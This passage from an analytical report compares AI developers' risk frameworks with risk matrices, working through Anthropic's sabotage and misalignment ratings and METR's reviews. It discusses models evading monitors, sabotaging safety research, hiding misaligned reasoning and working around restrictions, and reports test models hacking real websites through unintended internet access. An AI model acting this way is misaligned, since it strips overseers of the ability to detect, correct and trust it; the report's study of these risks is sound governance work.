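For loss of control, Meta looks for failures of the means of control, such as a model that evades its monitors, rather than estimating harm. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow such a failure, which in matrix terms sets the last probability in the chain to 1. This is cautious, and it means assessors don't have to make a guess they could hardly defend.

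Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defined some of these levels by whether a model's help would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording combines likelihood and severity but quantifies neither. Google DeepMind says it follows the capability tests with a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

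In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical capability levels. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the tracked levels trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both kinds of level.

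| Developer | Severity | Likelihood | What decides acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Considered, but no published limit | Holistic judgement of tiers, safeguards and residual risk |
| Meta | In words: "large-scale", "significant" | No probability; how much the model contributes to a scenario | Two named officers, if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
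| Google DeepMind | In words: "severe" | No probability in the level names; capability levels stand in for it | Capability levels, then an explicit judgement of acceptability |

### How a tier differs from a matrix cell

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into the waterworks' control system and release the chlorine. Wisakanto and colleagues split the probability of such a scenario into steps:

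P(harm) = P(the model has the capability) × P(somebody misuses it, if it has) × P(harm follows, if they do)

A cell in a risk matrix describes both the likelihood and the size of a harm, while a capability tier mainly describes what the model can do. Two models that are equally good at breaking into control systems belong in the same tier, even if one is open to everybody and the other only to 50 vetted security firms. If the yearly chance of misuse is 1 in 50 for the first and 1 in 5,000 for the second, the risks differ by a factor of 100. The capability alone doesn't show this difference, but a framework can allow for it when setting safeguards, and Meta partly builds it into the rating by assessing each planned form of release.

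A good safeguard moves a hazard to a lower cell on a matrix, but it usually leaves a model's capability tier unchanged, because the model can still do the same things if somebody gets past the safeguard. A tier is therefore closer to the military standard's "initial risk", which stays on file as a baseline. A framework that uses tiers needs another way to describe the residual risk.

Developers prefer capability tiers largely because they can test what a model can do, for example by giving it hacking challenges, but can't count the people who will want to carry out an attack. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) criticizes existing practice for estimating what models can do rather than the risk they pose. A tier is a reasonable trigger for safeguards when the probability that a capability will lead to harm is unknown, but it can't show that the remaining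 risk is small.

### A full matrix for AI risks

Wisakanto and colleagues estimate the later steps too. Their method comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace and quantify the chains of events behind accidents. It has six levels of severity, defined by deaths, damage, lost jobs, and political, economic, social and environmental effects. The death thresholds produce these bands:

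| Severity | Deaths | Highest divided by lowest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to under 20 | 20 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 to under 700 | 35 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 to under 40,000 | 57 | The September 11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 to under 3.5 million | 88 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million to under 500 million | 143 | The Second World War |
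| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | About 16 for today's population | A third world war |

The thresholds are rounded products of consecutive Fibonacci numbers: 21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each band up to the fifth is therefore wider than the one before. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this pattern because AI harms can cascade through society from a local accident to a global disaster. At the lower levels, one death and $10 million of damage are rated as equally severe. The top category in the military standard starts at the same two thresholds.

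The likelihood levels are mostly tenfold bands for the chance of the outcome within a stated period, such as one year. The grid combines them with severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood in the period | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: 1 in 10 to certain | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
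| 5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1: 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: 1 in a trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, points of access and possible effects on the world. They write scenarios for each, record their evidence and assumptions, and choose a severity level and a likelihood level. Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend using a team, whose members first make separate estimates and then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ. The team keeps the highest estimate that it still finds justified after this discussion.

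Here is the chlorine attack, with invented probabilities for one year:

1. The developer's tests leave it unsure whether the model could carry out the break-in, so it puts the chance at 1 in 2.
2. It puts the chance that somebody tries at 1 in 15. A red team (people hired to attack the system) got past the safety filter in 30% of attempts, so the chance of successful misuse is 1/15 × 0.3, or 1 in 50.
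3. Alarms and valves would usually prevent a deadly release, so the chance of one after a break-in is 1 in 50.

The product is 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. If the release would kill 60 people, the scenario has likelihood 5 and severity 2, which gives risk level 3.

The second step contains an easily missed mistake, because the 30% is for a single attempt and an attacker can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of getting past the filter at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, which raises the overall probability to about 1 in 1,500. The risk level remains 3 because 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,500 are in the same band. The band is wide enough that this error doesn't change the rating, but it would also hide a real threefold increase in danger.

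The assessor should also rate a worse outcome of the same hazard. Suppose an attack on many waterworks at once would kill 1,000 people and has a probability of 1 in 50,000, a tenth of the original estimate for one site. This scenario has likelihood 4 and severity 3, which gives an overall rating of 3, the same as for the attack on one site. If better filters and user vetting made misuse ten times less likely, both ratings would drop to 2.

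Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using risk levels to trigger monitoring, safeguards or a halt in deployment, but leave decision-makers to set the acceptance criteria, including whether a 3 or a 2 is acceptable.

### Testing the AI matrix

Cox's tests apply to this grid. Risk level 4 includes a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person, an expected harm of 0.01 deaths. It also includes a chance just under 1 in 10,000 of killing almost 3.5 million people, an expected harm of nearly 350 deaths. Two risks with the same rating can therefore differ in expected harm by a factor of almost 35,000.

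The grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 90% chance of killing 19 people is rated 4, while a 1.1% chance of killing 21 is rated 5, even though the first risk has 74 times the expected harm. This happens partly because the top two likelihood rows have the same rating in the first column, much like the top row of the waterworks' grid.

Other reversals may reflect a deliberate concern with the worst disasters. A 9 in 100,000 chance of killing 3 million people rates 4, with 270 expected deaths, while a 1 in 50 million chance of killing 500 million rates 6, with only 10 expected deaths. Ranking risks by p × cᵏ, where p is the probability and c is the number of deaths, gives the same order if k is at least about 1.65. Many people might accept that weighting for the near-collapse of civilisation, but it should be stated explicitly.

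The likelihood scale also has a gap. Level 1 stops at 1 in 100 million and level 0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so a 1 in a billion chance has no level. At that probability, a disaster that would kill 5 billion people has an expected harm of five deaths. The simplest fix is to extend level 1 downwards, since assessors can rarely defend such a small probability anyway.

The summary report shows the highest risk level for each group of scenarios and one overall maximum. This keeps a severe risk from being averaged away, but the maximum doesn't rise with the number of risks. If the assessor split each of the two chlorine scenarios into ten equally likely variants, every variant would rate 2 and so would the maximum, although the total danger would be the same. A second output counts the scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice that two entries had become 20.

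Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results won't be perfectly reproducible and that thorough assessments take substantial time and expertise. When they published, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests. A fair trial would give several teams the same model and compare their ratings, as researchers did with the Melbourne water authorities.

### Coloured zones without a grid

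Shanghai AI Laboratory combines the colours of a risk matrix with a tier system. For each kind of risk, its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is intolerable. The lines create three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with monitoring, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone calls for suspending development or release.

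The laboratory tested models in 2025 and placed none of them in the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Models have become much better since then, so these results are useful only as an example of how the zones work.

A model gets its colour from its performance on tests for one kind of risk, not from severity and likelihood, even though the colours look like those of a risk matrix. Yellow for persuasion and yellow for biological weapons therefore needn't mean similar expected harm, but an executive who sees both on one page could easily assume that they do.

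The yellow zone does have one benefit Cox wanted from a middle colour, because a slightly better test score doesn't move a model straight from routine release to suspension. Google's tracked levels, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* as tiers below the company's red lines, serve the same purpose.

### What comparative reviews found missing

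METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds as a common element, but the developers do not agree on how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative risk tolerance, specified a capability at which they would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

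Both reviews assessed versions of the OpenAI, Meta and Google frameworks that have since been updated. OpenAI's severity figures and Meta's rule for continuing to develop a critical model address some of the criticism, but neither company has added a maximum probability.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code, but lists safety frameworks for only five. Its section "Setting a Risk Tolerance" describes the Code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". The Code itself is a little looser, because a developer can meet its requirement for measurable tiers by using capability thresholds, without measuring the risk.

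The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard for tiers. They favoured quantitative tiers, because these show how a dangerous capability relates to expected harm, and recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantification is not workable. This would close the gap in the Code, because a developer would state the capability, the chain of events that leads from it to harm, and at least a rough estimate for each step.

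Wisakanto and colleagues also rated probabilistic assessment higher than developers' scaling policies on several criteria, including how well each method indicates safety and how fully it considers severity. These ratings are weak evidence because they were assessing their own method, though they rated both approaches "low" at enforcing objectivity.

### Which matrix faults carry over to tiers

Tiers in AI risk frameworks have almost the same range compression problem as risk matrices. OpenAI's tier 2 for chemical and biological weapons covers help with any known threat, from a chemical that might kill dozens to a germ that might kill millions. If every model in the tier gets the same safeguards, those safeguards will be too weak for the worst case or needlessly strict for the mildest. As with a matrix, the remedy is to split the tier where the difference in severity would change the decision.

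Tiers also rely on vague words. Readers probably differ over "meaningful", "substantial" and "significant" as much as they do over "unlikely" on a likelihood scale. A developer could easily check this by giving ten qualified people the same test results, asking each which tier the model has reached, and seeing how often they agree. Numeric cut-offs such as Meta's 75% make part of the decision reproducible, but they treat scores of 74% and 76% differently even though the difference may be chance. Meta reduces this problem by following the higher score with harder tests instead of an automatic refusal.

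Splitting risk into separate scenarios can also hide the total. A model could fall just short of a "substantial" contribution in each of ten scenarios and still add a worrying amount of risk overall. Risk could also build up unnoticed over time if developers compared each new model only with the previous one, because every step might look small. Fixed baselines prevent this gradual build-up from being missed. OpenAI compares the biological and chemical help its models give with the help available from 2021 tools, and Meta compares its scenarios with what people could do without general-purpose AI.

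Capability tiers mostly avoid the faults that come from combining two scales. Nobody multiplies a tier by a likelihood score, so the order of the tiers can't depend on how somebody numbered a second axis. Cox's worse-than-random result doesn't apply either, because a tier has only one scale. A smaller risk can still get a higher tier, as when a tier 3 model is open only to a few vetted users and a tier 2 model is open to everybody. This does little damage if the tier only triggers safeguards, but a board that divided its safety budget by tier could spend more on the smaller risk.

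Tiers also lack a check that a matrix provides. The waterworks' managers could calculate from their bands how much risk they had agreed to. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths doesn't allow this calculation, because there is no published probability to multiply it by. Readers therefore see the risk remaining after safeguards described only in words, such as "acceptable" or, in Anthropic's risk reports, "very low".

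## Judging "low" and "very low" in AI developers' risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports that use words to rate the risk of catastrophe from its models. METR has reviewed several of these reports, so readers can compare the company's ratings with an outside opinion. Meta also uses a verbal rating, "moderate or lower", but it describes how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe rather than how probable one is.

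### How the wording changed

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its AI models. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated the risk from the models it had deployed by that summer "very low, but not completely negligible". In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the post announcing the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote "not fully negligible". By February 2026, in a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had shortened the phrase to "very low but not negligible".

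Read literally, the short version is a slightly higher rating, because a risk that is "not completely negligible" could be almost negligible. The change was probably only stylistic, but readers can't be sure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under a new version of the company's safety policy, and it rated four kinds of risk. One was automated research and development, meaning AI that speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to AI systems that cause catastrophic harm themselves.

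| Date | Risk | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |
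| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research and development | Low |

A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the source of the April rating, called Claude Mythos Preview the company's best-aligned release so far. It still rated the risk higher than before because the model was far more capable than earlier ones and worked more independently. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors were a significant danger at that level of capability, but thought the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

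In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review that Anthropic generated with one of its own models and included in the report.

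Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from known types of weapon. It had rated the risk "very low but not negligible" without knowing that one of its safeguards had a gap. It now rates the risk at that time "low".

"Low" has had two meanings in these reports. In February, Anthropic summed up all four risks as "low", including the three it had just rated "very low", so "low" covered "very low", as the IPCC's "likely" covers "very likely". In August, "low" was a separate level, one step above "very low". The difference may have misled at least one reader. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, describes automated research as "staying" at "low", although the February table rates it "very low".

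The ratings don't all cover the same danger, either. In February, sabotage included innocent mistakes that a model might make in a high-stakes situation. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes", as well as use by outside customers, since few had access to the model. Both changes make the risk smaller. But the April definition refers to "significantly harmful outcomes" rather than February's "catastrophic outcomes", which could make the risk larger. "Higher than for previous models" may therefore compare slightly different risks.

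### The numbers the reports give

Anthropic's February and April summaries don't give a probability or time period for any rating, and the claims behind the August rating are stated only in words. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low but not negligible" was supposed to mean that the models did not pose a "significant" risk of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

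The February and April reports do put a number on one phrase. Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The number describes how much damage the sabotage would do. It doesn't describe how likely the sabotage is, so a reader who wants the added risk has to supply two more numbers:

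added risk = P(successful sabotage) × 0.5 × P(catastrophe without it)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without successful sabotage and 15% with it. If the probability of successful sabotage is 1 in 100, the added risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the added risk is 1 in 2 million. Someone could reasonably call either added risk "very low".

A second footnote in the February report is easy to misread. Anthropic explains that if AI models cause a 50% increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, the expected harm is about half that of the catastrophes themselves. This is true once the sabotage has succeeded. To estimate the expected harm before then, the reader must also multiply by the probability that the sabotage will succeed. If that probability is 1 in 100, the expected harm is about one two-hundredth that of the catastrophes.

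Anthropic also illustrates two likelihood terms with examples. It would consider harm from sabotage "very unlikely" if AI models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples are helpful, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell between them. It was highly capable at many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not fully reliable. In April, Anthropic kept the first example and changed "highly plausible" to "higher", which is even less informative.

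The size of the catastrophe matters too. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately doesn't adopt a legal threshold. A single incident that killed 60 people would meet the much lower threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100 chance of killing 60 people amounts to 0.6. If one developer followed Anthropic's usage and called the first risk "very low", while another followed the California law and called the second "low", a reader who compared the words would wrongly conclude that the second risk was greater.

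### How the August argument works

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its misalignment rating on eight numbered claims. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through them one by one. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that remains after safeguards. It then divides the main part of this risk among three kinds of misalignment:

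- **Known misalignment** is any kind that the company has reason to think exists, such as models that work around restrictions to finish a task.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so tests would probably reveal it.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would appear only in situations so specific that tests could miss them.

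For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Mowshowitz calls this an "accounting identity", which is true by definition but useful only to somebody who can measure the factors. Anthropic's estimates of them are verbal:

| Kind of misalignment | Whether it occurs, and the harm | Whether safeguards would prevent the harm |
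|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist (Claim 3); no claim rates the harm if it does | "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is "low", with less confidence than Claim 3 (Claim 4) | "Likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5) |

The table depends on the other claims. Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably couldn't hide misaligned reasoning or actions from the company. Claim 7 is that the eight ways of causing harm that Anthropic considered are sufficient. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

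From these claims, Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low", then raises its rating to "low" out of what it calls "an abundance of caution". Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but notices that Claim 8 already requires it. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The total must therefore be at least "low" even without the added caution, provided the word means the same thing in both places.

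The total risk could also be higher than "low", because several "low" risks can add up to more than the band's upper limit. Like the waterworks, Anthropic can't rule this out with words alone.

### Putting numbers on the words

A reader can try the US intelligence scale on the row for unknown pervasive misalignment. "Very unlikely" is 5–20% on that scale. "Somewhat likely" isn't one of its terms, but the nearest is "likely", at 55–80%. If safeguards have a 55–80% chance of preventing the harm, they have a 20–45% chance of failing to. The product runs from the two lowest values to the two highest:

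0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09, or 9%

This assumes that the misalignment would certainly cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards stopped it. If it would do so only one time in ten, the range falls to 0.1–0.9%. None of the eight claims includes a rating for this middle factor, so the reader has to guess it.

Few people would describe a 9% chance of catastrophic harm as "low". Even the 1% at the bottom of the range is a hundred times the limit that the waterworks set for a chlorine release that would put perhaps 20 people in hospital. Anthropic therefore probably means something smaller by "very unlikely". To explore how much smaller, the next table repeats the calculation with a different scale.

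| Scale | "Very unlikely" | Chance that safeguards fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 5–20% | 20–45% | 1–9% |
| IPCC | 0–10% | 0–34% | 0–3.4% |
| Waterworks, with the US figures for safeguards | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 20–45% | 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 22,000 |

The upper end of the first row is 450,000 times the lower end of the last. Someone who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is far too high would want development to stop if the first row were the right reading, but might hardly worry if the last row were. The wording of the August claims fits both. Readers without a scale will probably choose numbers nearer the first row, since the Dutch analysts and cadets who took the British yardstick test gave "highly unlikely" a median of 10%.

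The choice of scale also affects how well Anthropic's four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment support its conclusion. Tests of the models and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately misaligned models and a review of the training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines these into "very unlikely".

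Four moderate arguments can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the reader starts from even odds, and takes "unlikely" as 30% (odds of 3 to 7) and "somewhat unlikely" as 40% (odds of 2 to 3). Independent arguments multiply the odds:

3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/7 = 36/441, or about 0.082

Odds of 0.082 are a probability of about 7.5%, which is "very unlikely" on the US scale. But if the arguments overlap so much that they amount to only two, one "unlikely" and one "somewhat unlikely", the odds are 3/7 × 2/3 = 2/7, a probability of 22%, which is "unlikely". The verbal ratings alone don't show how much the arguments overlap.

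### Claims that depend on the same assumption

The arguments probably do overlap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If a model can hide what it is doing, its good record and test results mean less, and safeguards that depend on noticing bad behaviour are less likely to work.

This makes it risky to rate the factors one at a time and then multiply the ratings. In the invented example below, the chance that the models have strong covert capabilities is 20%, the lowest figure that counts as "unlikely" on the US scale.

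| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of pervasive misalignment | Chance that safeguards then fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can hide misalignment | 20% | 50% | 90% | 9% |
| Models can't hide it | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.8% |

The total is 9.8%. Suppose one team estimates the overall chance of pervasive misalignment and another estimates the overall chance that safeguards fail. The first team gets 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%, and the second gets 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. Both estimates are right, but their product is 4.8%, about half the true figure. The second team should have estimated how often safeguards fail when misalignment is present, which is 9.8/14, or 70%.

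Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 on much the same grounds. He argues that if pervasive misalignment exists and the company doesn't know about it, the company's checks have already missed it, so they give little reason to expect that the company will prevent the harm. He concedes that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

He also questions whether the company would notice. In one set of tests, he writes, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by similar events at OpenAI. These incidents bear on the assumption behind the other claims, so they should affect the whole argument rather than a single factor. The Next Web described the August increase as reflecting "uncertainty, not new evidence", which is not quite right, because the incidents were new evidence about how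 far to trust the argument.

The simplest way to avoid this error is to write out two or three complete cases, as in the table above, and rate each from start to finish. This also works with verbal ratings. For example, "Unlikely, but if true then safeguards would very probably fail" includes a warning that is missing from separate ratings of "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

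### What METR's agreement shows

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed two versions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but asked for more analysis in some places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version.

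METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, which rated the risk "very low". Its updated review found significant problems with the analysis and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues could disagree, and people who work on a model aren't neutral judges of it. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with "very low", although later evidence changed its assessment.

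A poorly supported rating can still be correct. An engineer who guesses that a pump will last the winter may well be right, but the guess is little help in judging the next pump. When a reviewer disputes a rating, readers need to know whether the reviewer thinks the risk is higher or only that the argument is weak.

By November, METR had seen much more, because Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was "low", but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

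The agreement on "low" is some evidence about the risk, because METR had good access and was evidently willing to disagree, having criticised Anthropic's earlier argument. But the two organisations may have had different probabilities in mind. If Anthropic uses "low" for anything below 1 in 100 and METR uses it for anything below 1 in 1,000, they could agree on the word while one thinks the risk is ten times as high as the other does. The two analysts who agreed that a ceasefire "could be broken" also had different probabilities in mind, and discovered this only when somebody asked them for numbers.

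The dispute about the threshold is more informative because two assessors can check the same evidence against a threshold, which they can't do with "low" until someone defines it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic considered AI to have made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. An outside reviewer can examine the same records and conclude that the speed has doubled, or that it might have.

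Readers can't check most of the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore can't work out from the data what METR means by "low".

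*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can test its reasoning but can't tell what it leaves out. A veto matters even when the company doesn't use it, because the public sees only reviews that the company allowed.

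Anthropic's AI-generated review suggests that omissions are a real concern. According to The Next Web, the review describes one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticizes the company for redacting an informative incident in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It deserves credit for publishing them, but having a model it trained review a report about its own models is no substitute for a review by an outsider with the same access.

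### The case for using words

Anthropic has respectable reasons not to publish a probability. To put a number on its April rating, it would have had to estimate how often a model attempts something catastrophic and how often the attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. Nobody has seen such an attempt succeed. Readers might assume that a figure such as 1 in 3,000 was based on observed cases, and trust it more than Anthropic did. One of Kent's opponents similarly complained about "bogus precision" in intelligence estimates.

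Words can also show a change that is too small or too uncertain for a number. "Very low, but higher than for previous models" shows that the risk had risen but stayed within its band, which the waterworks' coloured grid couldn't show. Readers of the reports from October 2025 to August 2026 can see that the ratings for misalignment and automated research rose and that Anthropic corrected a rating it had got wrong, which is useful to know when a company assesses itself.

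However, the direction of change is clear only if the rating keeps the same meaning. Anthropic changed what its sabotage rating covered between February and April, and in August it raised a rating mainly because it had become less confident. February's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" was clearer because it gave the level of risk and the confidence separately. After August, readers can't tell whether a return to "very low" would mean that the risk had fallen or only that Anthropic had become more confident.

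Verbal ratings also don't show how much a risk has changed. The step from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase. A company that can't defend an absolute probability may still be able to say roughly how much the risk has grown.

Finally, it isn't clear which decisions depend on the ratings. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test, partly on the grounds that the risks were "low". In April, it wrote that it would need to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. This suggests that "low" is the highest rating it intends to accept. If so, the August increase left no margin between the rating and the limit. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest internal model but was not slowing development broadly. The waterworks' table of decisions specifies in advance who must act when a hazard moves up a level,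 and a similar table would help readers of these reports.

### Questions to ask about a rating

Most of these questions don't require the developer to publish a precise probability, and a developer that can't answer them probably doesn't know what its own rating means.

- What event does the rating cover, which models does it cover, and over what period? A 1 in 1,000 chance per year is much worse than a 1 in 1,000 chance over the life of a model that the company will replace in months.
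- Does "low" describe the probability of the harm, or the probability multiplied by its size?
- What is the highest probability that the people who signed the report would still call "low"? They should write down their answers separately before comparing them.
- Is it the risk from one company or from the whole industry? In February, Anthropic undertook to describe both. If ten similar companies each add an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 100.
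- Which claims depend on the same assumption, and what would the rating be if that assumption were false?
- Since the last report, has the danger changed, or only the definition or the company's confidence?
- What could the outside reviewers see, and could the company stop them from publishing?
- Which rating would make the company delay or withdraw a model, and who would have to act on it?

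## Choosing between words, numeric bands and point estimates

An organisation can state a risk in undefined words, in words tied to numeric ranges, in numeric bands without words, or as a point estimate, preferably with a distribution showing its uncertainty. Suppose an AI developer writes that its model "must be very unlikely" to help somebody seriously damage a water supply. The table shows this tolerance in each of the four forms, using an invented limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, along with an estimate that would meet it.

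| Form | Tolerance | Estimate that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined words | Serious damage to a water supply with the model's help must be very unlikely. | Very unlikely |
| Words tied to ranges | In any year, it must be very unlikely (at most 1 in 1,000) that somebody uses the model to cut off water to 10,000 or more homes for at least a day. | Very unlikely (at most 1 in 1,000) |
| Numeric bands | The yearly probability of that event must be in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or in a lower one. | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
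| Point estimate with a distribution | The average estimate of that probability must be at most 1 in 1,000 a year, with at least a 95% chance that the true figure is below 1 in 200. | 1 in 5,000, with a 90% range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,500 |

The biggest improvement is between the first row and the second, and only part of it comes from the number. The writer also had to name an event, a size and a period, which an organisation can do even if it can't agree on a probability.

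Undefined likelihood words can seriously mislead people making high-stakes decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but they reported to him that it had "a fair chance of success". The person who wrote that phrase expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean favourable odds and approved the invasion.

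### How much accuracy rounding costs

Even a well-defined word covers a range, so replacing a number with a word discards some information. Friedman and colleagues measured how much, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 volunteer forecasters gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

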